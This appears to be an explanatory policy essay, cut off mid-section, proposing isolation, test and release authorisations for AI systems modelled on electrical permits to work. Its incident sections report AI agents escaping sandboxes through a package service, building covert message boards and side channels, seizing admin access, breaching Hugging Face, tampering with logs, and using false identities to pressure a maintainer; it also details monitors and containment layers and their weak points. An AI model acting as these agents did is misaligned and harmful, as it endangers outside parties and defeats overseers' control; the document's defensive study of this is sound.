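# Staged authorisation of changes to AI systems, and handover between teams

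## The three authorisations and where they come from

Staged authorisation controls dangerous work by requiring named people to sign a separate permission at each of three points, rather than one approval for the whole job. These points are when the equipment is safely isolated, when someone wants to test it, and when it goes back into use. Electricity networks, ships and railways all use some version of this for high-voltage work. Separate permissions can also govern changes to an AI system while a company trains, evaluates and deploys it.

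A *change* here means any alteration that can affect what an AI system does or can reach, whether to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or to its training data, rewards, prompts, tools, safeguards or infrastructure. An *isolation authorisation* is a signed statement that staff have cut off a named environment as specified and checked the result. A *test authorisation* is permission to train or test a named model version in a named environment, within stated limits and for a stated time. A *release authorisation* is permission to put a named version into use, inside or outside the company, under stated conditions. The *holder* of an authorisation is the named person who grants it and is accountable for it.

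No AI developer is known to have published all three authorisations as one scheme. The scheme takes its structure from industrial safety, and some of its parts resemble what AI developers already do. Where the text below discusses models rather than cables, it describes a proposal.

### Permits to work and sanctions to test

In industrial safety, a *permit to work* is a document that states who may do what work, where and under which precautions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes permits as a means of communication between those who manage and operate a site and those who do the work. Its examples of jobs that may need a permit include welding, entering a vessel, cutting into pipework that carries hazardous substances, and anything that requires electrical or mechanical isolation. When this communication fails, as it did on the Piper Alpha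 oil platform in 1988, people can start equipment that others have taken apart.

HSE lists among its key principles that a permit protects nobody by itself, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Permit to Work* (2026) contains the same warning. The protection comes from what people check before they sign and from the limits they then work within. *Permit to Work Systems*, a draft chapter of British guidance for ships, says that a permit should run for no more than 24 hours and that the crew should do only the work written on it.

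A *sanction to test* allows testing that the crew can do only after removing some of the precautions that a permit to work would keep in place. Several industries use both documents. Network Rail's *HV Distribution Equipment* refers staff to one set of instructions for permits to work, sanctions for test and circuit state certificates. In the wind industry, the Global Wind Organisation's *High Voltage Standard* (2025) has instructors teach when each document applies, who authorises it and where the process typically fails.

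### One job: repairing a high-voltage cable

Suppose a digger has damaged a buried high-voltage cable between two substations. The roles described below come from *Safety Rules and Guidance* (2025), the rulebook of National Grid, which owns the electricity transmission network in England and Wales.

While the cable is in service, a network controller in a control room has operational control of it. National Grid calls this person the Control Person (Operation). They make the cable available for repair and can use a certificate to pass temporary control of that part of the network to a safety controller, the Control Person (Safety). An Authorised Person, someone the company has appointed in writing to do switching, then opens the isolating devices at both ends of the cable and locks them open. A caution notice hangs at each of these points, and the keys go into a lockable box.

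National Grid defines "dead" as neither live nor charged. After a switch is opened to disconnect a cable, the cable can still hold a charge or pick one up by induction from a line beside it. So the crew checks a voltage detector on a known source, then uses it to test the conductor. Then they connect the cable to earth. This primary earth protects people if someone re-energises the cable by mistake.

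A Senior Authorised Person, the engineer who prepares and issues safety documents, then writes the permit, which specifies the equipment, the work, the points of isolation and the earths. The safety controller must consent before the engineer may issue it. By consenting, the controller confirms that the precautions are in place on the correct equipment and that procedures exist to keep them there until someone cancels the permit. If anyone finds a mistake after the controller consents, nobody may correct the permit. It has to end, and the engineer prepares a new one.

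The engineer signs the permit over to a Competent Person, who will lead the repair crew. Where reasonably practicable, the two first walk the site together so that the crew leader sees the locks and earths in person. The crew leader also signs the permit, with the time and date, and enters the crew's names on a register. No one starts work on the cable until this is done.

Once the new joint is finished, two people sign to close the permit. The crew leader clears it, which gives up the crew's authority to work, and the issuing engineer cancels it with the safety controller.

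The cable still cannot go back into service until engineers have tested whether the joint will hold at high voltage. The earth has to come off for the test, because otherwise the test current would flow straight into the ground. The issuing engineer therefore signs a sanction to test and gives it to a crew leader authorised for that procedure. (National Grid calls its own document for work that removes a primary earth a Sanction for Work.) *Permit to Work Systems* bars maintenance and repair under a sanction to test. If the joint fails, the crew restores the earth, the engineer cancels the sanction, and the repair resumes under a new permit.

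If the joint passes, the crew leader clears the sanction and the engineer cancels it. The switching staff then remove any remaining earths and unlock and close the isolating devices, and the network controller takes the cable back. Under National Grid's rules, returning a cable to service is a separate procedure from cancelling the safety document. National Grid defines operational service as being under that controller's operational control, so a finished and tested cable is out of service until the controller has accepted it.

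### Why the permit and the sanction must not overlap

The permit is a signed assurance to the crew that the cable is earthed and will stay earthed. The sanction allows other people to remove the earth and apply a dangerous voltage. If both were in force on the same cable, a jointer could be touching the conductor with bare hands while relying on an assurance that was no longer true.

The safety rules support this, but they differ in scope. Under *Permit to Work Systems*, an officer should not issue a sanction to test on any apparatus that already has a permit or another sanction in force. National Grid is more permissive in ordinary work, and has a procedure for issuing several safety documents at once so that different crews can share an area. But once a test involves dangerous voltages, or someone removes a primary earth under a sanction, no other safety document may be issued for the same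 high-voltage equipment or for any other high-voltage equipment that the test could affect. The restriction on other affected equipment matters a good deal for the comparison with software, where a test in one place can easily disturb work in another.

The rulebooks also differ on how many people they require. National Grid treats controlling the network, making equipment safe and doing the work as separate functions but lets one person perform all three. The Ministry of Defence never allows the officer who authorises a permit to be the person in charge of the task. The Ministry's rule is an example of *separation of duties*, under which no one person can both carry out a change and approve it.

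### The life of an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, begins as a network with billions of random numbers, called weights. In *pre-training*, a cluster of specialised chips runs for weeks or months, adjusting the weights to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing. Engineers periodically save a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the current weights. A pre-trained model has learned a lot about language and many facts, but it makes a poor assistant because it mostly continues whatever text someone gives it.

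*Reinforcement learning* comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, code that checks the answer, or another model. Many of the tasks are now long and require tools, such as writing and running programs or searching for files, so developers build practice environments for the model.

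In *evaluation*, testers measure what a version can do and how it behaves. For some tests they switch safeguards off to find out what the model can do without them. *Internal deployment* is use of the model by the developer's own staff or systems, before or without public release. *External release* makes the model available to customers through an app or a programming interface, or to anyone by publishing the weights for download.

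Real projects do not march through these stages in order. Evaluators test checkpoints from a run that is still going, staff use an early version while colleagues continue to train it, and a released model goes back for more training. People can change different things at each stage:

- During pre-training, engineers can change the data and how they filter it, the design of the network, the training code, the settings that govern learning, and who has access to the cluster and its checkpoints.
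- During reinforcement learning they can change the tasks, the rewards, the graders, the tools that the model may use, and the network connections of the practice environments.
- In evaluation the weights normally stay fixed. Testers vary the instructions, the tools, the time and computing power per task, and which safeguards are on.
- In internal deployment, administrators can widen or narrow the model's access to code, documents and accounts, choose which staff may use it, and adjust the monitoring.
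- After external release the operator can still rewrite the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), retune a *safety filter* (a separate program that blocks or flags dangerous requests and answers), connect new tools, or train the weights a little further.

At least half of these changes leave the weights alone. Yet a model that gains an email account can do things it could not do before, and loosening a filter can expose an ability the model already had. An approval that identifies only a set of weights does not cover these changes. The cable permit is a better pattern, since it records the locks and earths as carefully as the cable itself.

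### Mapping the authorisations onto the stages

The table sets out the question that the holder of each authorisation has to answer at each stage, and who that holder should be.

| Stage | Isolation authorisation | Test authorisation | Release authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Does the cluster have any connection, inward or outward, that is not on the agreed list? | May this run start with this data and code, and at which checkpoints must it stop for review? | None: nobody uses the model yet |
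| Reinforcement learning | Do the practice environments, tools or graders have any route to live systems? | May this checkpoint train on these tasks, with these rewards and tools, until this date? | None |
| Evaluation | Will the boundary hold if the model's own safeguards are off? | May these testers run this version, with these safeguards off, for this long? | None, though the results inform the later decision |
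| Internal deployment | Which company systems can the model reach, and who has checked that it cannot reach the others? | May a small group of staff try this new tool or permission first? | May staff or internal systems use this version, for which tasks and under what monitoring? |
| External release | Have staff closed the test accounts and privileges that customers must not inherit? | May the team try this new prompt or filter on a limited group of users? | May customers use this version, with these safeguards and limits? |
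| Who should hold it | A named security or infrastructure lead outside the team that trains the model | A named safety or evaluation lead who does not run the experiment | A named senior executive who answers for the results of use |

The columns have rough counterparts in the cable job. The isolation authorisation resembles the safety controller's consent, in which someone other than the crew confirms that the precautions are in place on the right equipment and will last. The test authorisation resembles the document that the issuing engineer signs over to a crew leader. The release authorisation resembles the network controller taking the cable back. For the release decision, the executive may want a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

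The cable job separates repair from testing, which reinforcement learning cannot do. A jointer repairs a dead cable and a tester energises it, under two documents that must not overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model has to run in order to learn, and each attempt changes it. The electrical equivalent would be repairing a live cable under a sanction to test, which the ship guidance rules out. A single test authorisation therefore covers both training and testing.

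The rule against overlap can still apply in a changed form. While evaluators are running a version with its safeguards off, nobody else should hold an authorisation to alter that version or the environment around it. If two teams share a cluster, a password store or an internet connection, National Grid's wider wording fits better, and the holder should look for any other work that the test could affect. The Ministry of Defence has a similar requirement. Its authorising officers must look for live permits that might interact with a new one, co-ordinate or restrict the work, and record any restrictions on the permits concerned.

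### Where the analogy is weak

A cable lies in one place, and a lock on the switch at each end controls it. A checkpoint is a file that anyone with access can copy, and locking one copy does not affect the others. Cancelling a test authorisation does not delete copies the testers have taken, and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall them. National Grid expects the description on a permit to match the label on the equipment. For a checkpoint, the nearest thing to a label is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show which version somebody has, but not how many copies exist. Copying also lets testers work on a duplicate while the original stays in service, and lets a developer who regrets a change go back to an earlier checkpoint, which a repair crew cannot do with a cable.

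Unlike electricity, a model may look for ways past the boundary that contains it. A model with tools can write and run programs, send messages and use any password it finds, and if training rewards only the finished task, a route through the boundary may score as well as a legitimate one. One of National Grid's drafting rules seems worth borrowing here. An engineer may not list the equipment under repair as one of the precautions that make the repair safe, with a narrow exception for fitting and removing certain portable earths. By the same reasoning, a model under test should not be able to alter the boundary around it, and should not operate the monitor that watches it. It is less clear how far the rule extends, but a developer who uses one copy of a model to supervise another is arguably relying on the model as a precaution against itself.

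AI systems have no equivalent of the voltage detector either, which takes minutes to use and gives a reading that two engineers will agree on. Staff can check that a given machine is not running a model, roughly as an engineer checks that a circuit is dead. But a holder who must sign for training or release needs to know what the model will do when it is running, and can only sample its behaviour. A version that behaves well on ten thousand test prompts may behave badly on the next one, or may behave differently when its inputs do not look like a test. A release authorisation will therefore always rest on somebody's judgement of incomplete evidence, which is a good reason to write the conditions of use into it.

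With AI models, the danger also runs in the opposite direction. National Grid's rules concern only the safety of persons and aim to make workers "Safe from the System", with the crew inside the boundary and the hazard outside. An AI model is a hazard inside the boundary, and most of the people at risk are elsewhere and have never heard of the test. Permit systems benefit, with almost no extra effort, from workers' concern for their own safety, which gives a jointer a strong reason to check the lock before picking up his tools. That check is weaker in AI testing because a researcher whose test environment leaks will probably face only minor personal consequences.

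National Grid defines isolation as a gap that cannot fail electrically, but a boundary made of software settings can fail whenever someone edits a setting. A closer comparison in the rulebook is some switchgear insulated by pressurised gas, which stays isolated only while the gas is dense enough. The engineer marks such a point on the permit, and the safety controller keeps telephone numbers for both the engineer and the crew leader. If the pressure drops, an alarm goes to the control staff, who alert the safety controller. An isolation authorisation for an AI system needs a similar arrangement, because the person who signs it can vouch for the boundary only as it was when somebody checked it.

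## Authorising isolation

The person who signs an isolation authorisation for an AI system assures the test team that nothing the model does inside a named environment will affect anything outside it. In July 2026 this kind of isolation failed at OpenAI, and *agents* (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or browser) broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has published enough about the failure to show what an isolation authorisation would have to cover.

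### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how these runs should have been contained. Each run had its own container, a walled-off part of a computer where the agent could run programs. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access, and most agents to work without contact with one another. Agents still had to install software, so they fetched it from an internal package service, which could reach the internet to download packages.

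The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent faced a task that it could not complete without the internet and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the package service. Four days later another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as unauthorised internet access.

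On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and to get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and built a new copy with the known flaws fixed. The leaders of that response still did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access again and a new message board.

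Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents went there looking for answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network, and said so publicly on 21 July.

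About eight weeks therefore passed between the first sighting and anyone at OpenAI understanding it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a brief by a UN scientific panel that likewise says that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May and grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ on how far the delay was a fault. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for 27 June at least, when responders had correctly described a breach of the boundary but left the run going. Under a permit-style rule, that discovery would have ended the authorisation automatically, however serious the on-call staff thought it was.

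OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, denied all outbound traffic from the affected environment and removed the package service from it. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the internal model family behind most of the activity and secured the weights, but on 29 July staff found and shut down one more checkpoint. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August. Yet the incident may not have been reportable under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

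### Drawing the boundary and listing the paths

OpenAI had tested and validated its *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, but the agents got out through a service that the sandbox allowed them to use. An engineer who considered only the container to be the boundary could have signed for the sandbox in good faith. The boundary has to include everything the model can act on, and the holder has to inspect each service inside it as closely as the container.

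Once the boundary is drawn, the holder needs a list of every path across it. For a cable, these paths are the switches at its two ends. A research cluster has far more paths, and some do not look like connections.

Network routes are the obvious place to start, including indirect ones, where a machine with no internet access can fetch something through another machine. The service that looks up internet addresses is also a route. A fault in its configuration let a model in training at OpenAI reach the internet on 20 September 2026.

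The list should also include shared services, which an engineer working from memory would probably leave out because researchers don't think of them as tools for the model. After July, OpenAI cut down the connections out of its research systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining connections, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Shared hardware belongs on the list too, because the agents also found a way to signal to each other through the processor, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported.

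A password or access key can be a path even when the network looks sealed. OpenAI had given many runs the same credentials for the package service, and the agents used them to build the message board without having to break anything. Agents can also leave keys behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model found key material from earlier agent activity and used it to make itself an administrator. An environment may no longer be clean after a run, so the list has to cover anything earlier runs left behind.

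Staff also cross the boundary when they copy results out, upload data and change settings from their desks. Physically disconnecting a data centre from the internet would end remote access. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it. If the developer accepts remote access, the authorisation should name who has it.

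### Closing a path, and telling a model that it is closed

The safest default is to block everything and then open what the work needs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set its computing clusters to refuse all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it. OpenAI has replaced the live web in training with an "offline world", a stored collection of web pages where agents can practise searching and browsing. Without such a substitute, researchers whose work depends on a connection will ask for it back.

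Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access does not remove that access if the network has a route out. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models had been told they had no internet access but reached real systems from a partner's wrongly configured test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the false statement contributed to what followed, since it may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

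Anthropic now wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open by mistake. A claim that there is no connection would then be false, and a model that finds the connection has some reason to treat the rest of the prompt as fiction too.

Instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. When OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, giving the model the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But evaluators may run a test thousands of times, so even a hundredth of a high rate can mean several break-ins. The test authorisation should list the prompt among the limits on the work, but the isolation holder should not count it as a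 closed path.

### Testing the closure from inside

Anthropic admitted in an August 2026 post that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Among other things, it lacked a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed where it should be.

It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the configuration before each evaluation, and it follows the same practices internally. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the interface through which the agent calls the model, and the access keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Before a run, the testers have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the escape attempt, which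 runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain the model if it escaped the first.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 give similar advice for training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run itself, after a safety analysis, and attacking every service the model could reach. Using the run's own checkpoints makes sense because an older or weaker model may miss a gap that the new one would find.

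If the model finds no way out, the boundary may be sound, but the model may also have lacked the skill or time to find a gap, or found one and not reported it. The cable crew guards against a similar mistake by first trying the voltage detector on a known live source. Engineers could likewise open a harmless path on purpose in a copy of the environment and see whether the test finds it. Anthropic's guidance has no such step. Engineers should also run conventional security scans, which do not depend on the model's cooperation.

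Anthropic also recommends that testers confirm each task is solvable, because agents faced with an impossible one often look for a way around it. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent), yet those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board in July. Some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents probably spent longest on them, so the time spent may explain some of the difference. The holder of an isolation authorisation still has good reason to ask what the model will be working on, since some tasks make agents far more likely to try to get past the boundary.

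### A second check, a lock and an expiry time

The engineer who closes the paths is poorly placed to notice one missing from the list. A second person should look for omissions first, then repeat the tests on the live environment. Reading and signing the first engineer's report is not enough. OpenAI has had some of the necessary controls since at least 2024, when it described requiring several people to approve access to sensitive resources and tightly restricting who could alter the code that configures its infrastructure, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024). However, a developer could follow these rules without anyone checking that a particular sandbox was sealed.

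Once both people are satisfied, they lock the configuration. According to OpenAI's technical report, gaps often open by accident, when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Any edit to a listed path, even an improvement, should therefore end the authorisation, much as a mistake on a National Grid permit ends the permit. The lock must also prevent the model from changing the configuration. OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a research job, or a service an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary.

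An isolation authorisation could expire after a set time, a set number of runs or a set amount of computing power, whichever limit comes first. The ship guidance allows a permit to last 24 hours. A time limit protects against slow drift in the configuration, but it does little against thousands of agents searching for a gap in parallel. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, and agents reached the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, when a one-day certificate signed at the restart would still have been valid.

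### The layers OpenAI described in November 2026

By the autumn OpenAI had stopped treating the sandbox as the main barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents containment during research as a set of layers: restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, a cluster cut off from the internet, and continuous *red-teaming*, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses.

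The sandbox limits which programs an agent can run and what those programs can access. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, isolates them from the physical machine. The cluster's network rules form a separate barrier, so an agent that escapes the sandbox should still have no way out of the cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already set out the principle in August that compromising a single job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

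The red-teaming results from October are the best available evidence on how well this works, though OpenAI produced them itself. Its agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels between agents. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. The weaknesses in the metrics, logging and authentication services did, however, give the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network, but its assurance at that point depended on both the isolation and the monitors.

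OpenAI has also made this red-teaming part of the safety case it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed securely. This is probably the closest practice to an isolation authorisation that developers have described publicly, because the decision to proceed depends on someone having recently attacked the boundary.

### Can anyone certify a boundary against a capable model?

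A sceptic could still object to the signature because the list contains only the paths that somebody thought of. In July the agents combined flaws that neither OpenAI nor the makers of the software knew about. OpenAI now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The United Nations panel, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, warns that preventing a critical incident today offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model that the boundary must contain next week does not yet exist when the holder signs.

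The objection defeats any certificate that simply declares an environment secure. It does not defeat one that states what people tested, with which model and when. An invented example might read:

> On 4 March two named engineers checked environment 7 against a list of 23 paths. In 600 hours of escape attempts, checkpoint 1180 found no route out. This authorisation covers the locked configuration and checkpoints up to 1200. It ends on 11 March or after 2,000 runs, whichever comes first.

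The certificate clearly does not guarantee that the isolation will hold. A team that wants to run checkpoint 1300 can see that the certificate does not cover it and has to request another test. The allowance of twenty checkpoints is a judgement and could be wrong if the model suddenly improves, but it is written down, so others can challenge it.

The certificate may be wrong, so the developer also needs monitoring that can detect an escape after the boundary has failed. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but was not running them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according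 to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay overstates how well a monitor works if its designers already know what the incident looked like. The system also flagged the escape of 20 September within 15 minutes, which is better evidence because nobody had scripted that escape.

Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for authorising isolation beforehand. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and its earliest incident, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained about this in a letter to the company. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

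Monitoring also has to keep working during the failures it is meant to detect. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. Some agents also tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. The means of stopping a run must also be independent of the run itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model without relying on the job's own code.

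None of this would have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders understood much of the alert but the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. An isolation authorisation can include the same rule from the start by listing the signs that cancel the authorisation, such as any unlisted connection or any contact between runs that should be separate. Staff on call then only have to decide whether the sign is real.

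## Authorising training and testing

A test authorisation records whether a particular model may run inside a certified boundary, which tools it may use, and which of its safeguards will be switched off. An engineer can certify the boundary without knowing what anyone plans to do inside it. The authorisation needs its own signature because many tests only work once staff have removed a precaution, and the people who know why it must be removed are seldom the people who checked the boundary.

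### Why a test needs its own permission

If OpenAI had left its filters on for ExploitGym, it would have learned how well the filters worked but very little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Other tests need an extra tool, such as a browser or a command line. Training can involve fewer precautions too, since a checkpoint from early in reinforcement learning may not yet refuse harmful tasks.

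With the filters off, more depends on the boundary. The security lead who signed for the boundary knows the network routes but may not know whether the test is worth the risk, while the evaluation lead knows why the filters are off but may not know that the package service exists. If one person signed for both the boundary and the test, they would probably be guessing about one of them.

The permissions also last for different lengths of time. A certificate for a locked environment might cover a week of tests by several teams, and each test can end without affecting the certificate. But if the certificate lapses, every test that relies on it has to stop.

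OpenAI moved towards case-by-case permission after the Hugging Face incident. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever the work could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

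### What the authorisation has to fix

The table continues the invented example of environment 7 and shows what a test authorisation for a hacking evaluation there might contain.

| Item | Invented entry | Why it needs writing down |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Number 1180, identified by its hash, with no further training | A later checkpoint may have abilities that nobody has tested |
| Environment | Environment 7, under the isolation authorisation of 4 March | The test must stop if the isolation lapses |
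| Tools | A command line and a stored copy of the package library | Staff may be tempted to add a tool halfway through to rescue a failing test |
| Disabled safeguards | Cyber filter off, all monitoring on | Somebody has to switch the filter back on afterwards |
| Permitted targets | Twelve machines in the practice network and nothing else | The model may be able to reach machines that nobody meant it to attack |
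| Duration | From 09:00 on 6 March to 18:00 on 8 March, or 400 runs | Agents working in parallel can do weeks of work in an afternoon |
| Monitoring | Live review of every tool call by a program outside the environment | Staff who read transcripts later cannot prevent anything |
| Stop conditions | Contact with an unlisted machine, messages between runs, or five minutes without monitoring | Nobody should have to debate during an alert how serious it is |
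| Person on call | A named engineer and a deputy, either of whom can stop every run | An alert at three in the morning needs someone with the power to act |

A training run is harder to describe because the weights keep changing. The authorisation can name the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the rewards and the graders, and set the checkpoint at which training must pause for review. In the example, a run that starts from checkpoint 1180 could go no further than 1200, where the isolation authorisation ends. Frequent reviews slow the work, but a new ability is more likely to go unnoticed if reviews are far apart. One way to choose the interval is to start with smaller runs. While its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

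The form should cover monitoring because monitoring costs money and a team in a hurry may want to skip it. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Small programs called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a fragment of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

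The stop conditions should also specify how quickly somebody must act. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore be outside the boundary for about an hour even if everyone met these targets. Staff can respond faster than this. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes after it was raised, according to Business Today. Still, an automatic pause seems the better default for a test with its safeguards off, because the engineer on call then has to justify restarting the test rather than interrupting it.

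### Internet access in the UK institute's tests

The permitted targets are the easiest item to leave out, because the list of tools seems to cover them. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before the public can use them, shows why the targets need their own line.

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models over 122 runs, in virtual machines that isolated the agents from its other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that the models' developers normally use to block cyber misuse. Both were common practice in such tests.

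In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of a vigilant person rather than a technical barrier.

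Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

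AISI stresses that no model escaped. The sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's own systems, and none of them tried to break out of it. An isolation authorisation could have accurately listed the internet connection as open, but AISI had no limit on what the agents could do with that connection.

AISI says it allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools for the task and so that conditions would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Downloading tools only requires fetching files from a few known sites. Realism is harder to provide, since a real attacker can go anywhere and write to anyone. But even a realistic test doesn't require the agent to contact real strangers, because evaluators could supply imitation websites and people. These would be less faithful than the real internet, so AISI would have to accept somewhat weaker evidence about what the model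 could do.

An agent that can request a software package over a network connection may also be able to use it to reply to a forum. The permission therefore has to name both the destinations and the kinds of action allowed there, and network controls should enforce as much of it as they can. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had not previously been clear that models with *alignment* training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, needed these instructions.

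The model's version also mattered. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If each authorisation names a checkpoint and then expires, nobody can carry the old judgement over to a new model without noticing. Somebody has to assess the risk again for each new model, although they may still get it wrong.

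The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then ended every run within an hour, but AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. It is now introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of an evaluation. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it had already done for its other evaluations, and staff must now justify internet access.

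Part of the problem was that in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI is adding checks that each challenge can be solved by the intended route, but these will not be enough, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the scope. It is also unclear when the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real. This uncertainty makes little difference to the person signing an authorisation, since an agent can still do harm if it mistakes a stranger for part of the challenge.

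### The safety case behind the signature

A completed form shows the holder what will happen in a test, and the safety case explains why the test would be safe. People usually associate safety cases with finished products, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy and also to develop, which includes training it. The wider scope matters here because both the Hugging Face break-in and the AISI incident happened during tests, not in public use.

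A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument that somebody else can check. Here is an invented one for the test in environment 7:

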